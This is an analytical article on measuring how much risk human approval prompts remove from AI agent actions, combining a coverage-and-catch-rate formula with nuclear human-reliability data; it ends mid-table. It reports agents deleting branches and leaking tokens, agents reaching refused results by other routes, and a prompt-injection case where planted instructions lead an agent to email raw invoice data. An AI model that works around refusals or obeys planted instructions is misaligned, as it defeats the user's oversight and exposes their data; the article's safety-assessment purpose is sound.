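# How much risk a human approval step removes from AI agent actions

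## What an approval step does and how to express its value

An AI agent is a language model connected to other software so that it can run commands, edit files, send messages or change records for a user. Each request the model makes to that software is a tool call. Most tool calls are harmless, but Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists exceptions from the company's internal incident log: agents deleted remote code branches after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's access token to a compute cluster, and tried to restructure a live database.

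An approval step is a common safeguard that holds an agent's proposed action until a person (the approver) allows or refuses it. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, found approval steps in 15 of the 21 production agent systems they examined. Anyone estimating the risk of running such an agent has to decide how far to lower the estimate because of the approval step. Knowing that a person approves the actions is not enough to decide this, since the reduction in risk can be anything from nothing to nearly everything.

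### One approval from start to finish

OpenAI's developer guide *Guardrails and human review* gives the example of a customer-support agent with a tool that cancels orders, which the developer has marked as needing approval. When a customer asks to cancel order 123, the model produces a tool call with the order number. Before the call runs, the software records an interruption, pauses the run, and returns the pending call to the application with a saved copy of the run's state. The application can then ask a person to approve or refuse the call. Once the person answers, the run resumes from the saved state, and the tool cancels the order only if the person approved. The answer can come hours later because the application can store the state.

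The loop in that guide's sample code prints a message that approval is required, then approves every pending call without involving a person. This is presumably a placeholder, but a product that used it unchanged would pause as designed and remove no risk, because any reduction in risk has to come from the decision made during the pause.

Products differ in what they show the approver and which responses they offer. Some prompts contain only "Allow this action?", according to Wang and colleagues, and the typical production prompt shows the raw command on a single line. File edits often come with a side-by-side comparison of old and new text. Many tools add an "always allow" button, which turns off future prompts of the same kind, and at least one framework lets the approver edit the action before allowing it. AWS's *Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* recommends that unanswered requests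 time out and trigger a safe fallback, typically blocking the action.

Views also differ on what should wait for approval. In the most common arrangement, the approver reviews each command or tool call separately. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, works this way in Manual mode, where, according to Anthropic's documentation, it stops before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network. In plan mode, the agent reads and explores, writes a plan, and normally cannot edit the source code until the user approves the plan. The user can then review each edit or hand the rest to auto mode, where a second model reviews actions in the user's place. Approving a plan can therefore release many actions that the approver has seen only as a description. Auto mode is now the built-in default for Claude Code's interactive sessions, so users have to opt into approving each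 command themselves.

A third arrangement reserves human review mainly for high-impact actions. Under the AWS guidance, read-only operations proceed without approval, low-risk changes go to one reviewer, and payments, deletions and outside communications get stricter treatment. Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, describe the routing as a sequence of rules that blocks actions on the deny list, passes those on the allow list, and sends the rest to a human. The sorting depends on whether an action can be undone and how much damage it would do if wrong.

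### Coverage, catch rate and the risk that remains

The same two numbers describe all of these arrangements. Coverage, q, is the share of expected harm that comes from actions that wait for an approver before taking effect. The catch rate, c, is the probability that the approver refuses a harmful action sent to them. The miss rate, m, is 1 − c.

Take a year of use, and let R be the harm to expect over that year with no approval step: for each thing that could go wrong, its probability times its cost, all added up. Actions that never wait account for (1 − q) × R, and the approval step leaves that part alone. Actions that do wait account for q × R, of which the approver stops the share c and lets through the share m. What remains is

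(1 − q) × R + q × (1 − c) × R = (1 − q × c) × R

The step has therefore removed a share q × c of the risk. The risk reduction factor, which is the risk without the safeguard divided by the risk with it, comes out as

1 / (1 − q × c)

A factor of 1 means no benefit, and a factor of 10 means that a tenth of the risk remains.

Suppose 60% of the expected harm comes from actions that wait for approval. An approver who never misses a harmful action then reduces expected harm by a factor of 1 / (1 − 0.6), or 2.5. More training for the approver cannot raise this maximum, because the other 40% of the harm comes from actions the approver never sees. The table gives the factor for a few combinations.

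| Coverage q | c = 0.25 | c = 0.5 | c = 0.9 | c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.08 | 1.18 | 1.37 | 1.43 |
| 0.6 | 1.18 | 1.43 | 2.17 | 2.5 |
| 0.9 | 1.29 | 1.82 | 5.26 | 10 |
| 1 | 1.33 | 2 | 10 | no risk remains |

Large factors are hard to reach because even a factor of 10 requires q × c to be 0.9, so neither q nor c can be below 0.9. The value of a better approver also depends on coverage. Raising the catch rate from 0.9 to 1 lowers the remaining risk from 46% to 40% of the original when q is 0.6, but from 10% to zero when q is 1.

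Counting actions instead of harm can give the wrong q. An agent might ask before 95% of its actions and still have low coverage if most of the damage comes from the other 5%. Strictly speaking, c also needs to be weighted by harm. For example, an agent might make ten harmful requests in a year, nine that would each cost $1,000 and one that would cost $91,000. An approver who refuses the nine and allows the $91,000 one has a catch rate of 90% by count but prevents 9% of the harm. A plain count works only if approvers catch expensive mistakes about as often as cheap ones.

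The formula also assumes that a refusal stops the harm, but an agent may keep looking for other ways to finish its task. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners handle permission decisions, one interviewee refused several requests, watched the agent continue with another approach, and could not tell whether it still respected the boundary. Anthropic's auto mode guards against this when its reviewing model refuses an action. The system tells the agent not to work around the block, and after three refusals in a row or twenty in a session, it stops and turns to the human. Where refusals do not always hold, the share of risk removed needs a third multiplier, the fraction of refused harms that are prevented. If q is 0.6, c is 0.5 and one refused harm in five happens anyway, the step removes 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 24% of the risk instead of 30%.

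A less obvious assumption is that R stays the same when a team adds the approval step. If the team gives an agent production credentials *because* someone will approve its actions, the step has raised the risk it is meant to reduce. The agent should then be compared with the one the team would have run without the step.

### Why an approval rate is not a catch rate

The easiest number to collect from a running product is the approval rate, the share of all prompts that users allow. For Claude Code it is 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). We can infer almost nothing about c, or about how carefully people check, from this rate alone.

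Suppose users review 100,000 requests, of which one in 1,000 is harmful, and refuse 3,000. The refusals could include all 100 harmful requests, for a catch rate of 1, or none of them, for a catch rate of 0. The log shows 97% approval in both cases. Users refuse 2.9% of harmless requests in the first case and 3.0% in the second, but measuring this difference also requires knowing which requests were harmful.

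An approval rate limits the catch rate, c, only when harmful requests outnumber refusals. If 5% of prompts were harmful, a 97% approval rate would cap c at 0.6, because there would be only three refusals for every five harmful requests. Harmful requests are presumably much rarer in ordinary coding work, so a 97% approval rate would not limit c there.

Anthropic takes the 97% approval rate as a sign that many users click through by reflex, though it grants that most of the prompts are probably safe. Many users may well do this, but the approval rate can't establish it. Anthropic also notes that users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual requests, which is somewhat better evidence that people engage more with plans. The 39% still isn't a catch rate, because people reject plans for many reasons unrelated to danger, such as preferring a different design.

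Measuring c requires counting decisions on harmful requests alone. Anthropic did this in a separate experiment, swapping a dangerous-looking command into one prompt per tester, and 143 of 1,053 testers refused it, a catch rate of 13.6%. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants in the human-in-the-loop condition approved 96 of the 238 prompts that showed an action beyond the agent's remit, so m was about 0.40 and c about 0.60. With coverage of 0.6, those catch rates would give risk reduction factors of 1.09 and 1.56. The gap is not very surprising, because the tasks and requests differed a lot between the two experiments, but both factors are far below the ceiling of 2.5.

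Approvers also make the opposite mistake of refusing harmless actions. In evaluating its automated reviewer, Anthropic separates false negatives (dangerous actions let through) from false positives (benign actions blocked), and the same distinction works for people. False positives waste time and annoy people, but only the false negative rate enters the risk formula, so someone who refuses everything gets a perfect c while making the agent useless.

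In practice the two errors trade off. The first, deliberately cautious stage of Anthropic's reviewer missed 6.6% of a small set of real overstepping actions and blocked 8.5% of ordinary ones. Adding a second stage of more careful reasoning cut the wrongly blocked share to 0.4% but raised the misses to 17%. If one action in 1,000 were harmful, the cautious stage alone would block about 85 safe actions for every harmful one attempted, compared with about 4 for the full version. The same arithmetic applies to a human approver, which is one reason to report the false refusal rate next to c. People with work to finish are unlikely to put up with dozens of needless refusals, so a catch rate that depends on them is unlikely to last.

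### What human reliability analysis can contribute

For decades, engineers have used human reliability analysis to estimate how often people fail at defined tasks. Boring (2012), in *Fifty Years of THERP and Human Reliability Analysis*, traces its first formal method to a 1962 symposium led by Alan Swain, whose group at Sandia Laboratories then worked mostly on the assembly of nuclear weapons. The Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP) was extended to reactors in the 1970s and became central to American reactor safety work after the Three Mile Island accident. The analyst breaks a job into small tasks, identifies what makes each one easier or harder, and estimates the probability of each failure. These estimates go into the plant's risk model alongside those for equipment failure.

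The basic unit is the human error probability, the chance that a person fails at a task each time it comes up. Where records exist, Swain and Guttmann (1980), in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, calculate it by dividing the number of times people made an error by the number of opportunities to make it. The miss rate m is the human error probability for an approver, calculated as the number of harmful requests approved divided by the number of harmful requests shown. It differs from the overall approval rate because it excludes harmless requests, which offer no opportunity for a miss. The handbook gives a range with most of its estimates. For example, ".01 (.002 to .02)" means a best guess of 1%, with about a 10% chance that the true value lies outside the range.

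Noticing someone else's mistake is a different task from avoiding one's own. According to Boring, skilled actions typically have error probabilities between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. If those rates applied to approvals, reviewers would catch 99% or more of errors, which the two experiments above contradict. The handbook gives separate estimates for a checker's failure to detect errors and has a chapter on dependence, the tendency of one failure to make the next more likely.

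Borrowing numbers from another setting is normal in this field. Bell and Swain (1983) explain in *A Procedure for Conducting a Human Reliability Analysis for Nuclear Power Plants* that most of the handbook's estimates come from work outside power plants that involved similar behaviour, and they tell analysts who find better data to use it. Swain and Guttmann warn that assuming people will always follow their instructions makes error estimates too optimistic. A company policy stating that reviewers will read every command is such an instruction, so it should not count as evidence about c.

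The analogy is weak in places. Bell and Swain assume licensed, qualified staff with at least six months in their present jobs, working under normal conditions in a reasonably comfortable control room. An agent's approver can be anyone with an account, and is often in the middle of another task. Most of Bell and Swain's tabled probabilities also concern rule-based actions. They say there is relatively little information on errors of interpretation, and approvals require a lot of interpretation. For example, whether it is safe to delete all the temporary files in a project directory depends on how that project works, as Wang and colleagues point out, and the command looks the same either way.

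Both nuclear documents exclude malice and cover only people who mean well but sometimes fail. Most approvers fit that description, but the requests they review may originate with an attacker, who can plant instructions in a web page or file that the agent reads. The resulting request may be built to look routine. In ordinary checking work, such as looking for a valve that a colleague left open by accident, nobody has disguised the error, so an error rate taken from that work probably understates how often an approver would wrongly approve an attacker's request.

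None of this produces precise numbers. Swain and Guttmann did not expect it to. In 1980 they described the field as barely out of its infancy, but they thought their probabilities were good enough for comparing one arrangement with another. Staff at the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, have since developed a general method and gathered human error data for it from an extensive literature review. Rough estimates can still be enough, because the practical question is usually whether an approval step cuts risk by a factor of 1.1, 2 or 10, and those are far enough apart to distinguish.

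## Finding which harmful actions reach the approver

An assessor can estimate coverage by following each possible harm from the agent's proposal to the damage and noting every point where the approval step could fail to prevent it. Reliability engineers draw this as an event tree, which starts from one event and splits wherever two outcomes are possible, with a probability on each branch. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the chance of reaching its end.

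For an approval step, the starting event is an agent proposing a harmful action. The approver prevents the harm only if the answer to all of these questions is yes:

1. Does the action trigger a prompt?
2. Does the prompt come before the harm?
3. Does the prompt show what makes the action harmful?
4. Does the approver refuse?
5. Does the refusal stop the agent from reaching the same result another way?

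Questions 1 and 2 together give coverage, q, and question 4 gives the catch rate, c. The other two need letters of their own. Let v be the share of the waiting harm whose prompts show the danger, and let s stand for the earlier multiplier, the share of refused harm that really doesn't happen. The approval step then removes a share q × v × c × s of the risk, and the risk reduction factor is

1 / (1 − q × v × c × s)

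With v and s both equal to 1, this is the basic formula again.

This table is for a hypothetical team whose coding agent would cause $100,000 of expected harm a year without an approval step. The shares are illustrative, and each applies only to the harm that gets as far as that question.

| Question | Share with the answer yes | Harm still on the path | Harm that gets through here |
|---|---|---|---|
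| Triggers a prompt? | 0.5 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Prompt comes before the harm? | 0.9 | $45,000 | $5,000 |
| Prompt shows the danger? | 0.7 | $31,500 | $13,500 |
| Approver refuses? | 0.5 | $15,750 | $15,750 |
| Refusal stops the harm? | 0.8 | $12,600 | $3,150 |

The approval step prevents $12,600 of harm, for a risk reduction factor of 1.14. Someone who knew only that the agent asks for approval and that approvers catch half of harmful requests might set q to 1 and overestimate the factor as 2. If approvers caught every visible danger, the factor would rise to only 1.34. Because the shares multiply, it would rise by the same amount if every harmful action triggered a prompt instead.

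Multiplying averages can give the wrong figure for the share of harm that both triggers a prompt and is visible in it. Suppose half of a team's expected harm comes from direct deletions, where 90% of the harm triggers a prompt and 90% of that is visible in the prompt. The other half comes from scripts that leak data, where both figures are 10%. The averages are 50% and 50%, which multiply to 25%, but the actual share is 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 41%. In other cases, multiplying averages overstates the share. It is safer to draw a small tree for each kind of harm and add up the dollars prevented. Past incidents and near misses can supply the list of harms, and the agent's current settings show which of them would trigger a prompt.

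### Actions that never wait

Default settings differ a lot between products. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) compared six coding agents and found that three of them (Codex, OpenCode and Cursor) let their built-in tools write anywhere in the project without asking. Claude Code, Gemini CLI and VS Code Copilot ask first. For files outside the project, some products ask, some refuse access, and Cursor allows it. A coverage estimate made for one product is therefore of little use for another.

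Many users then loosen the defaults. As of June 2026, according to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking. About 5% allowed every shell command, and another 43% had rules such as "allow anything that starts with python". A Python program can delete files or send data over the network, so Anthropic considers these rules essentially the same as allowing everything. If both percentages are shares of all active users, as seems likely, almost everyone who had made a rule had made a very broad one. The share of users with a rule was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. Also, 25% of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips all permission checks.

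These figures allow a rough bound on the first branch of the tree for harm done through shell commands, if we assume that harm is spread evenly over sessions and that users with broad rules account for 48% of sessions. The share of sessions with meaningful prompts is then between 27%, if none of the bypassed sessions belong to those users, and 52%, if all of them do. The true share could be higher, because a rule for Python still leaves an ordinary deletion command waiting for approval, but it can't exceed the 75% of sessions that don't start in bypass mode. The risk reduction factor is therefore at most 4, even if approvers catch every harmful action that reaches them.

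Coverage also falls as people gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that users with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in roughly 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Part of this increase may be people changing a default they never liked. The same research found some form of human involvement in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, but in 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. If complex tasks carry more of the risk, which seems likely but which Anthropic did not measure, the average overstates coverage of the riskier tasks. Only 0.8% of the actions looked irreversible, so they would barely affect an average across all actions.

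Wang and colleagues note that "always allow" clicks and session-wide permissions keep widening what an agent may do, and that no product has a principled way of narrowing it again. An estimate of q made on the day a team adopts an agent will probably be too high six months later. Broad permission can also cover more than the user intended. One practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* gave an agent access to a whole workspace so it could change one project, and the agent changed other projects too.

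Automated reviewers leave even fewer actions for the person to review. Anthropic's auto mode allows file reads and edits inside the project without review and sends shell commands, web requests and most other actions to a reviewing model. Gomes and McPeak report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that only about 7% of chats using a similar feature in Cursor interrupt the user at all. These arrangements may well be safer overall, but mainly because of the model. The person's coverage is only the share of expected harm that comes from actions the model passes on to them.

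Zhong and colleagues compiled the best collection of cases where these gaps led to damage, with 290 public reports of agents misusing file access between February 2024 and March 2026. They took 205 from GitHub issues and the rest from social media, product forums, blog posts and a US government database of software vulnerabilities. They left out duplicates and cases where the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action. Of these reports, 158 described confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated an attack, and 83 described a flaw without demonstrated impact. The researchers labelled 100 reports by hand, had an AI agent label the full set, and reviewed its work.

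In 80 of the 290 reports, one cause was that the user had switched on automatic approval. Zhong and colleagues think these users accepted the risk because the alternative was answering hundreds of prompts per session. This fraction isn't the share of harm that skips the approver. When a prompt works, there is usually nothing to report, so successes are missing from the data. Some other reports also involved actions that never triggered a prompt, because the product's own rules allowed them. And a truncated file counts as one report, the same as a wiped drive. The collection can still supply scenarios for the tree. For example, 42% of the cases with actual or demonstrated harm involved files outside the project folder, which a team could easily overlook if it thinks of its agent as editing one codebase.

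### Prompts that come too late

Of the practitioners surveyed for *Let the Agent Do It?*, 52.3% said they check the output after an agent finishes, and 69.2% said they interrupt or redirect the agent while it works. Either practice counts towards q only if the person steps in before the damage is done. Anthropic found that experienced users, who use auto-approve more often, also interrupt more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a sign of active monitoring, which seems fair, but interrupting does little to prevent a deletion that takes a fraction of a second.

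An agent can also ask for approval at the wrong step. Suppose it reads a file of passwords without asking, prints them into a log that the whole company can see, and then requests permission to email the log to a contractor. Refusing the email keeps the passwords from the contractor, but the rest of the company can still see them. The assessor should treat these as two harms and count the exposure within the company as not covered by the approval step.

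Late review still has some value when the damage is reversible. In the file-damage study, 31% of the cases with a known outcome were easy to recover from, 29% took substantial effort, and 40% involved permanent loss of at least some data. It makes sense to credit the recoveries to backups and version control, since a person who notices the damage can do little without them.

### Prompts that hide the danger

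An action with an uninformative prompt counts toward q because it waits for a person, but in practice such a prompt is nearly as bad as none. Zhong and colleagues found uninformative approvals among the causes in 31 of their 290 reports. One example is a prompt to run "python3 setup.py", a routine-looking command for installing software. Approving it authorizes whatever code the file contains, but the prompt shows none of it.

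*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives a cleaner example. A user asks an agent to remove old build files and recompile, and the agent proposes "make clean && make". In one workspace this deletes only files that the build can regenerate. In another it deletes the source code and its history, because the project's build file defines "clean" differently. An approver who sees only the command can't tell these cases apart, so they refuse the same fraction of harmful requests as of harmless ones. If they refuse 3% of requests, as Claude Code users do, the $13,500 of hidden harm in the table would shrink by about $300 after allowing for refusals that fail, so leaving that reduction out of the tree makes almost no difference.

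We can therefore estimate v by comparing the prompt each harm on the list would produce with the prompt for a harmless version of the same action. If the two look identical on screen, v is zero for that harm. The difference can be subtle. In an incident Anthropic describes, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name. A prompt showing only the job's identifier would have looked fine to anyone who didn't know whose job it was.

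A person can open the script before approving it. Cursor's reviewing model does this because, as Gomes and McPeak note, the safety of a command like "python script.py" depends on the file. People do this less reliably. Of the 107 practitioners who answered the permission questions in *Let the Agent Do It?*, 31.8% said they check the file named in a request, 33.6% skim requests, and 20.6% approve by default. About a third said they had become less careful over time. These answers are self-reported by volunteers recruited through professional contacts and social media, so their real habits may be worse.

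More encouragingly, 76.6% of respondents to the same survey said they look more carefully at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. That should help with a plain deletion command, but much less with a script that deletes files, because the approver sees only a request to run a script.

An estimate can count v twice if it uses a value of c measured on a mix of clear and uninformative prompts. That value already includes the effect of the uninformative prompts, so v should be 1. Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers used commands that were clearly dangerous as written, so its catch rate needs a separate v.

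### Harm spread over several steps

Sometimes a request is harmful only because of what the agent did earlier. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor summary totals only. Partway through, the agent reads a vendor's note with planted instructions and copies the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. It then asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The user has approved the auditor as a recipient, the agent may send email, and the file name is unremarkable. But the file contains the raw rows copied several steps earlier, so sending it would break the user's instruction to share only totals.

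Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative violation, as opposed to a local one, which a reviewer can recognize from the request itself, such as a transfer to a forbidden recipient. They had 80 volunteers make 12 decisions each, half of them on unsafe requests, which included both kinds of violation. With a conventional prompt that gave a short description of the action, participants approved 66 of 120 unsafe requests, or 55%. The prompt evidently helped them tell unsafe requests from harmless ones, since they refused 45% of the unsafe requests but only 10 of 120 harmless ones, or 8%. Participants did better with prompts that showed more of the history. In real use, far fewer than half of requests are unsafe, so reviewers would probably catch less than 45% of the unsafe ones.

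In the event tree, it helps to find the last step at which a refusal would still prevent the harm and check what the approver sees there. In the invoice example, that step is the email. It triggers a prompt in time, so it counts towards q, but v is zero with a conventional prompt. The earlier copying step might not trigger a prompt if the product allows edits inside the project.

A longer chain gives the approver more chances to stop it, but if every step looks harmless, the approver can stop it only by luck, by refusing a request that looks harmless. With a 3% refusal rate for such requests and three independent prompts, the chance of stopping the chain is 1 − 0.97³, or about 9%.

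### Refusals that do not hold

The last branch covers refusals that don't prevent the harm. The interviewee mentioned earlier was using Codex in a mode that was supposed to ask for permission. Codex carried on after several refusals, and the interviewee felt that it had worked around them. *Let the Agent Do It?* rightly cautions that an agent that carries on may have found an acceptable alternative rather than bypassed the refusal.

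Agents tend to keep working when they are blocked. In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) ran 12 coding agents on a standard set of programming tasks, with and without strict limits on network access, file writes and privileges. On the tasks that remained solvable, the share of runs that failed by stopping early rose only from 2.4% without limits to 2.7% under the strictest ones. The extra failures were mostly runs that ran out of time or ended in a wrong solution. However, only about a third of the runs under the strictest limits recorded a blocked action, and getting around a failed download by building the tool from source is usually harmless, so the experiment doesn't give a value for s.

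*From Denial to Detour* (Lian, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence for this. Nine models reached a refused result another way in 3% to 30% of simulated runs, even with no attacker and no hint towards an alternative. That would put s between 0.70 and 0.97, but the refusals came from a software policy and every scenario had an alternative available.

A team can also build s from its parts. Let a be the probability that, after a refusal, the agent tries another route to the same harm, and r the probability that the approval step stops that second attempt. Then

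s = 1 − a × (1 − r)

If the agent tries again a quarter of the time and the step stops a fifth of those attempts, s is 1 − 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.8, the value in the table. The formula ignores third attempts. Coverage matters for the second attempt as well as the first, because r is zero when the second route doesn't trigger a prompt.

Part of the problem is that a "no" can mean different things. *Let the Agent Do It?* distinguishes telling an agent not to read a password file from telling it not to attempt anything that needs the password, and recommends that products let users say which they mean. Lian and colleagues argue that a refusal should apply to the effect of the proposed call, not only the call itself.

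How much effort s deserves depends on the rest of the tree. In the worked example, increasing s from 0.70 to 0.97 raises the risk reduction factor only from 1.12 to 1.18. For a tightly controlled agent with q and c both at 0.95 and prompts that always show the danger, the same change raises the factor from 2.7 to 8.

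## Choosing a starting error rate from data on human checkers

To fill in the fourth branch of the event tree, an assessor needs m, the rate at which approvers miss harmful requests whose danger is visible on the screen. The best figure would come from counting misses by the team's own approvers, but a team assessing a new agent won't have that count yet. It can start from published estimates of how often people overlook errors in someone else's work, then adjust for how approving an agent's actions differs.

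### How THERP arrives at a probability

Bell and Swain work through an example in which operators cool down a reactor after a small coolant leak. For each possible operator error, the analyst finds the closest task in the handbook and writes down its nominal probability. Forgetting one step of a long written procedure without boxes to tick has a probability of 0.01. For misreading a number, the probability is 0.006 on a chart recorder and 0.001 on a digital display. For reaching for the wrong switch, it is 0.003 if only the labels distinguish the switch from its neighbours, and 0.001 if the panel groups switches by function.

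Each nominal value comes with an error factor, which is 3 for most tasks in this example. Analysts usually treat the nominal value as the median of a lognormal distribution, a lopsided curve with a long tail towards high error rates. Dividing the median by the error factor gives the 5th percentile, and multiplying it by the error factor gives the 95th. A value of 0.01 with an error factor of 3 therefore ranges from about 0.003 to 0.03.

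The analyst then adjusts for working conditions. The operators in the example are dealing with an emergency, so Bell and Swain double the probabilities for step-by-step tasks and multiply those for continuous monitoring by five. An operator who leaves the control room to check valves also has to wear protective clothing, which doubles the probabilities again. The chance of forgetting a valve check rises from 0.01 to 0.04. Where the handbook gives no multiplier, the analyst picks a value nearer the upper bound if the real situation is worse than the one described, and nearer the lower bound if it is better.

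The two remaining adjustments are for dependence between errors and for recovery factors, which are anything that can still put things right after someone makes a mistake. An approver is a recovery factor for the agent's mistakes.

A lot of this is judgement, as Bell and Swain acknowledge. They base the nominal values on a mixture of data and judgement, and the bounds on judgement alone, so the bounds are not statistical confidence limits. They call the decision about whether a plant matches the handbook's assumed conditions "highly subjective". They also note that many of the handbook's estimates are the same number, which suggests that its authors were often choosing between a few round values. The sources Swain and Guttmann list in their 1980 draft include plant records, military data, laboratory experiments with artificial tasks, and expert opinion. More than 25 years after the final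 edition, *Validating THERP* was still working out what a full-scale validation of the method would involve.

An assessor who borrows numbers from THERP should also copy its record-keeping. Bell and Swain want analysts to write down which entry they used, why they changed it and what they assumed, so that someone else can disagree with a particular step.

### The handbook's values for checkers

The 1983 final edition of Swain and Guttmann's handbook has a table of probabilities that a checker will fail to detect someone else's error, which is the event that matters here. The main entries appear below. All have an error factor of 5, and their ranges stop at 1, the maximum probability. The handbook doesn't give the means, which follow from the medians and the error factor.

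| Kind of check | Median miss rate | Range | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine check, using written materials | 0.1 | 0.02 to 0.5 | 0.16 |
| Routine check, no written materials | 0.2 | 0.04 to 1 | 0.29 |
| Special one-off check, with something to alert the checker | 0.05 | 0.01 to 0.25 | 0.08 |
| Check that needs active participation, such as a special measurement | 0.01 | 0.002 to 0.05 | 0.016 |
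| One member of a two-person team checking the other, or a second checker on a routine task | 0.5 | 0.1 to 1 | 0.56 |
| Check on equipment whose state affects the checker's own safety | 0.001 | 0.0002 to 0.005 | 0.0016 |

In a routine check with written materials, such as using a list to confirm that a colleague left each valve in the right position, the checker misses one error in ten. Without the list, they miss one in five. If somebody orders a special check and the checker has a reason to expect trouble, they miss one in twenty.

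Active participation makes a much bigger difference. A checker who has to take a measurement can't glance at the work and agree, and misses one error in a hundred. In a two-person team, by contrast, one person performs the task while the other reads out the procedure and checks, and the reader misses half of the performer's errors.

The handbook assumes qualified staff throughout, yet its highest value is 500 times its lowest, so the differences come mostly from what the check requires a person to do and what that person stands to lose. An assessor can therefore infer very little about m from knowing only that the approvers are "senior engineers".

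The means matter because of how m enters the risk formula. The risk that remains rises in direct proportion to m, so when m is uncertain, the expected remaining risk depends on its mean. For a lognormal distribution,

mean = median × exp(σ² / 2), where σ = ln(error factor) / 1.645

With an error factor of 5, σ is about 0.98 and the mean is about 1.6 times the median, or a little less where the cap at 1 matters. If every harmful action waits for an approver (q = 1) and the median miss rate is 0.1, the risk reduction factor is 10 using the median but about 6.4 using the mean. Putting the handbook's median straight into the formula therefore overstates the risk reduction factor by more than half.

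#### Do these values already include dependence?

A checker who trusts the person they are checking will miss more errors. If the table already accounts for this, adding a separate correction would count the effect of trust twice.

The values are best read as including the effect of ordinary trust between colleagues, because each one is the probability of missing an error *given that someone else has made it*. Their sizes support this reading. Reading a display or following a written step, which is much of what a checker physically does, has error probabilities of roughly 0.001 to 0.01 in Bell and Swain's example. Routine checkers fail at least ten times as often, and the obvious explanation is that they expect the work to be fine. The 0.5 for a two-person team is also almost exactly what THERP's formula for "high dependence" gives for a checker who would rarely fail alone.

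There is a case for the other reading, because Bell and Swain's procedure adjusts for dependence after assigning nominal values, and an analyst following the steps mechanically would adjust these entries too. Applying high dependence to the 0.1 for routine checks would raise it to 0.55. That would erase most of the difference between a routine checker and a two-person team, which makes little sense if they were given separate entries on purpose. It is safer to correct only for the ways people rely on an AI agent more than on a colleague.

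### What later methods and observed detection rates add

SPAR-H (Standardized Plant Analysis Risk-Human) is a quicker method that fits on a few worksheets, which Kelly and Boring (2009) reproduce in *Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)*, a training course for the US nuclear regulator. It has only two base values, 0.01 for diagnosis and 0.001 for action, which the analyst multiplies by factors for conditions such as time, stress, complexity, experience and the quality of the display.

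Approving a tool call is almost entirely diagnosis, because the approver must work out what the command would do. The action part covers slips, such as clicking "allow" while meaning to refuse. SPAR-H adds the error rates for diagnosis and action, so an approver under good conditions would fail 1.1% of the time.

SPAR-H's diagnosis value of 0.01 is for good conditions, and conditions are often worse. A poor display multiplies the value by 10 and a moderately complex situation by 2, which together give 0.2. A missing or misleading display multiplies it by 50, which alone gives 0.5. An analyst can therefore justify almost any error rate from 0.01 upwards, so SPAR-H doesn't help much in choosing between 0.1 and 0.5.

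It also behaves oddly when several things are wrong. Plain multiplication can push a probability above 1, so with three or more unfavourable factors the analyst switches to

0.01 × F / (0.01 × (F − 1) + 1)

where F is the product of all the multipliers. Take an approver with barely enough time (×10) and a poor display (×10). Two unfavourable factors mean plain multiplication, and the result is 0.01 × 100 = 1. Now make the command moderately complex as well (×2). F becomes 200, the new formula applies, and the probability *falls* to 0.67. Results in this region are best read as "high" and nothing more precise.

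The base value of 0.01 describes a person making their own diagnosis, so it can't serve as an approver's miss rate. The worksheets in *P-203* (Boring and Gertman, 2016), a later version of the course, add dependence on an earlier error in a separate step. Moderate dependence raises 0.01 to 0.15, which is between THERP's 0.1 and 0.2 for routine checks. This agreement is only slightly reassuring, because SPAR-H took its dependence formulas from THERP.

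IDHEAS-ECA, a newer method from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), calculates the probability of error from the ways a person's thinking can fail and the conditions that make each failure more likely. For example, an approver might overlook the dangerous part of a command, or see it and misjudge what it does. The method uses error data that NRC staff collected from published research, so its evidence is broader and more recent than the 1983 handbook's. It suits a team that wants to know *why* its approvers miss things, but it requires a lot of detail for a first estimate, whereas the checker table gives one number for the whole event.

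Software inspections provide observed detection rates on material much closer to what approvers read. In a set of 308 inspections, individual reviewers found about 53% of the faults, a miss rate of 0.47. This is more than twice THERP's median for routine checks without written materials, though well inside its range. The gap is not very surprising, because seeing whether a valve is open is easier than finding a fault in a program, which may require following the logic.

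Software inspectors know that finding faults is the job and have good reason to expect some, so they should do better than an approver who wants to get on with their work. But inspectors also read long documents and look for faults of every kind, many of them subtle, while an approver may face a single line that deletes a database. For a long script or a large code change, 0.47 looks like a fair starting value and possibly an optimistic one, but it is probably too pessimistic for an attentive person checking a short, plainly destructive command.

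Evidence on quality inspectors is less useful for setting a starting error rate, but it bears on the handbook's claim that written materials halve the miss rate. Fosshage's *The Effect of Job Performance Aids on Quality Assurance* describes an experiment at Sandia in which an observer used a simple checklist to verify a basic assembly task as another person carried it out. The job aid had only a limited effect on observers' performance. A team that adds a guidance panel to its approval prompt should not assume that its miss rate has fallen from 0.2 to 0.1.

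### Matching agent approvals to published checks

The table below pairs common kinds of approval with the most similar human check that has a published miss rate. The risk reduction factors are calculated from the mean miss rates, on the assumption that every approval prompt shows the danger and every refusal stops the action.

| Approval | Closest published check | m, median (mean) | Factor at q = 0.6 | Factor at q = 0.95 |
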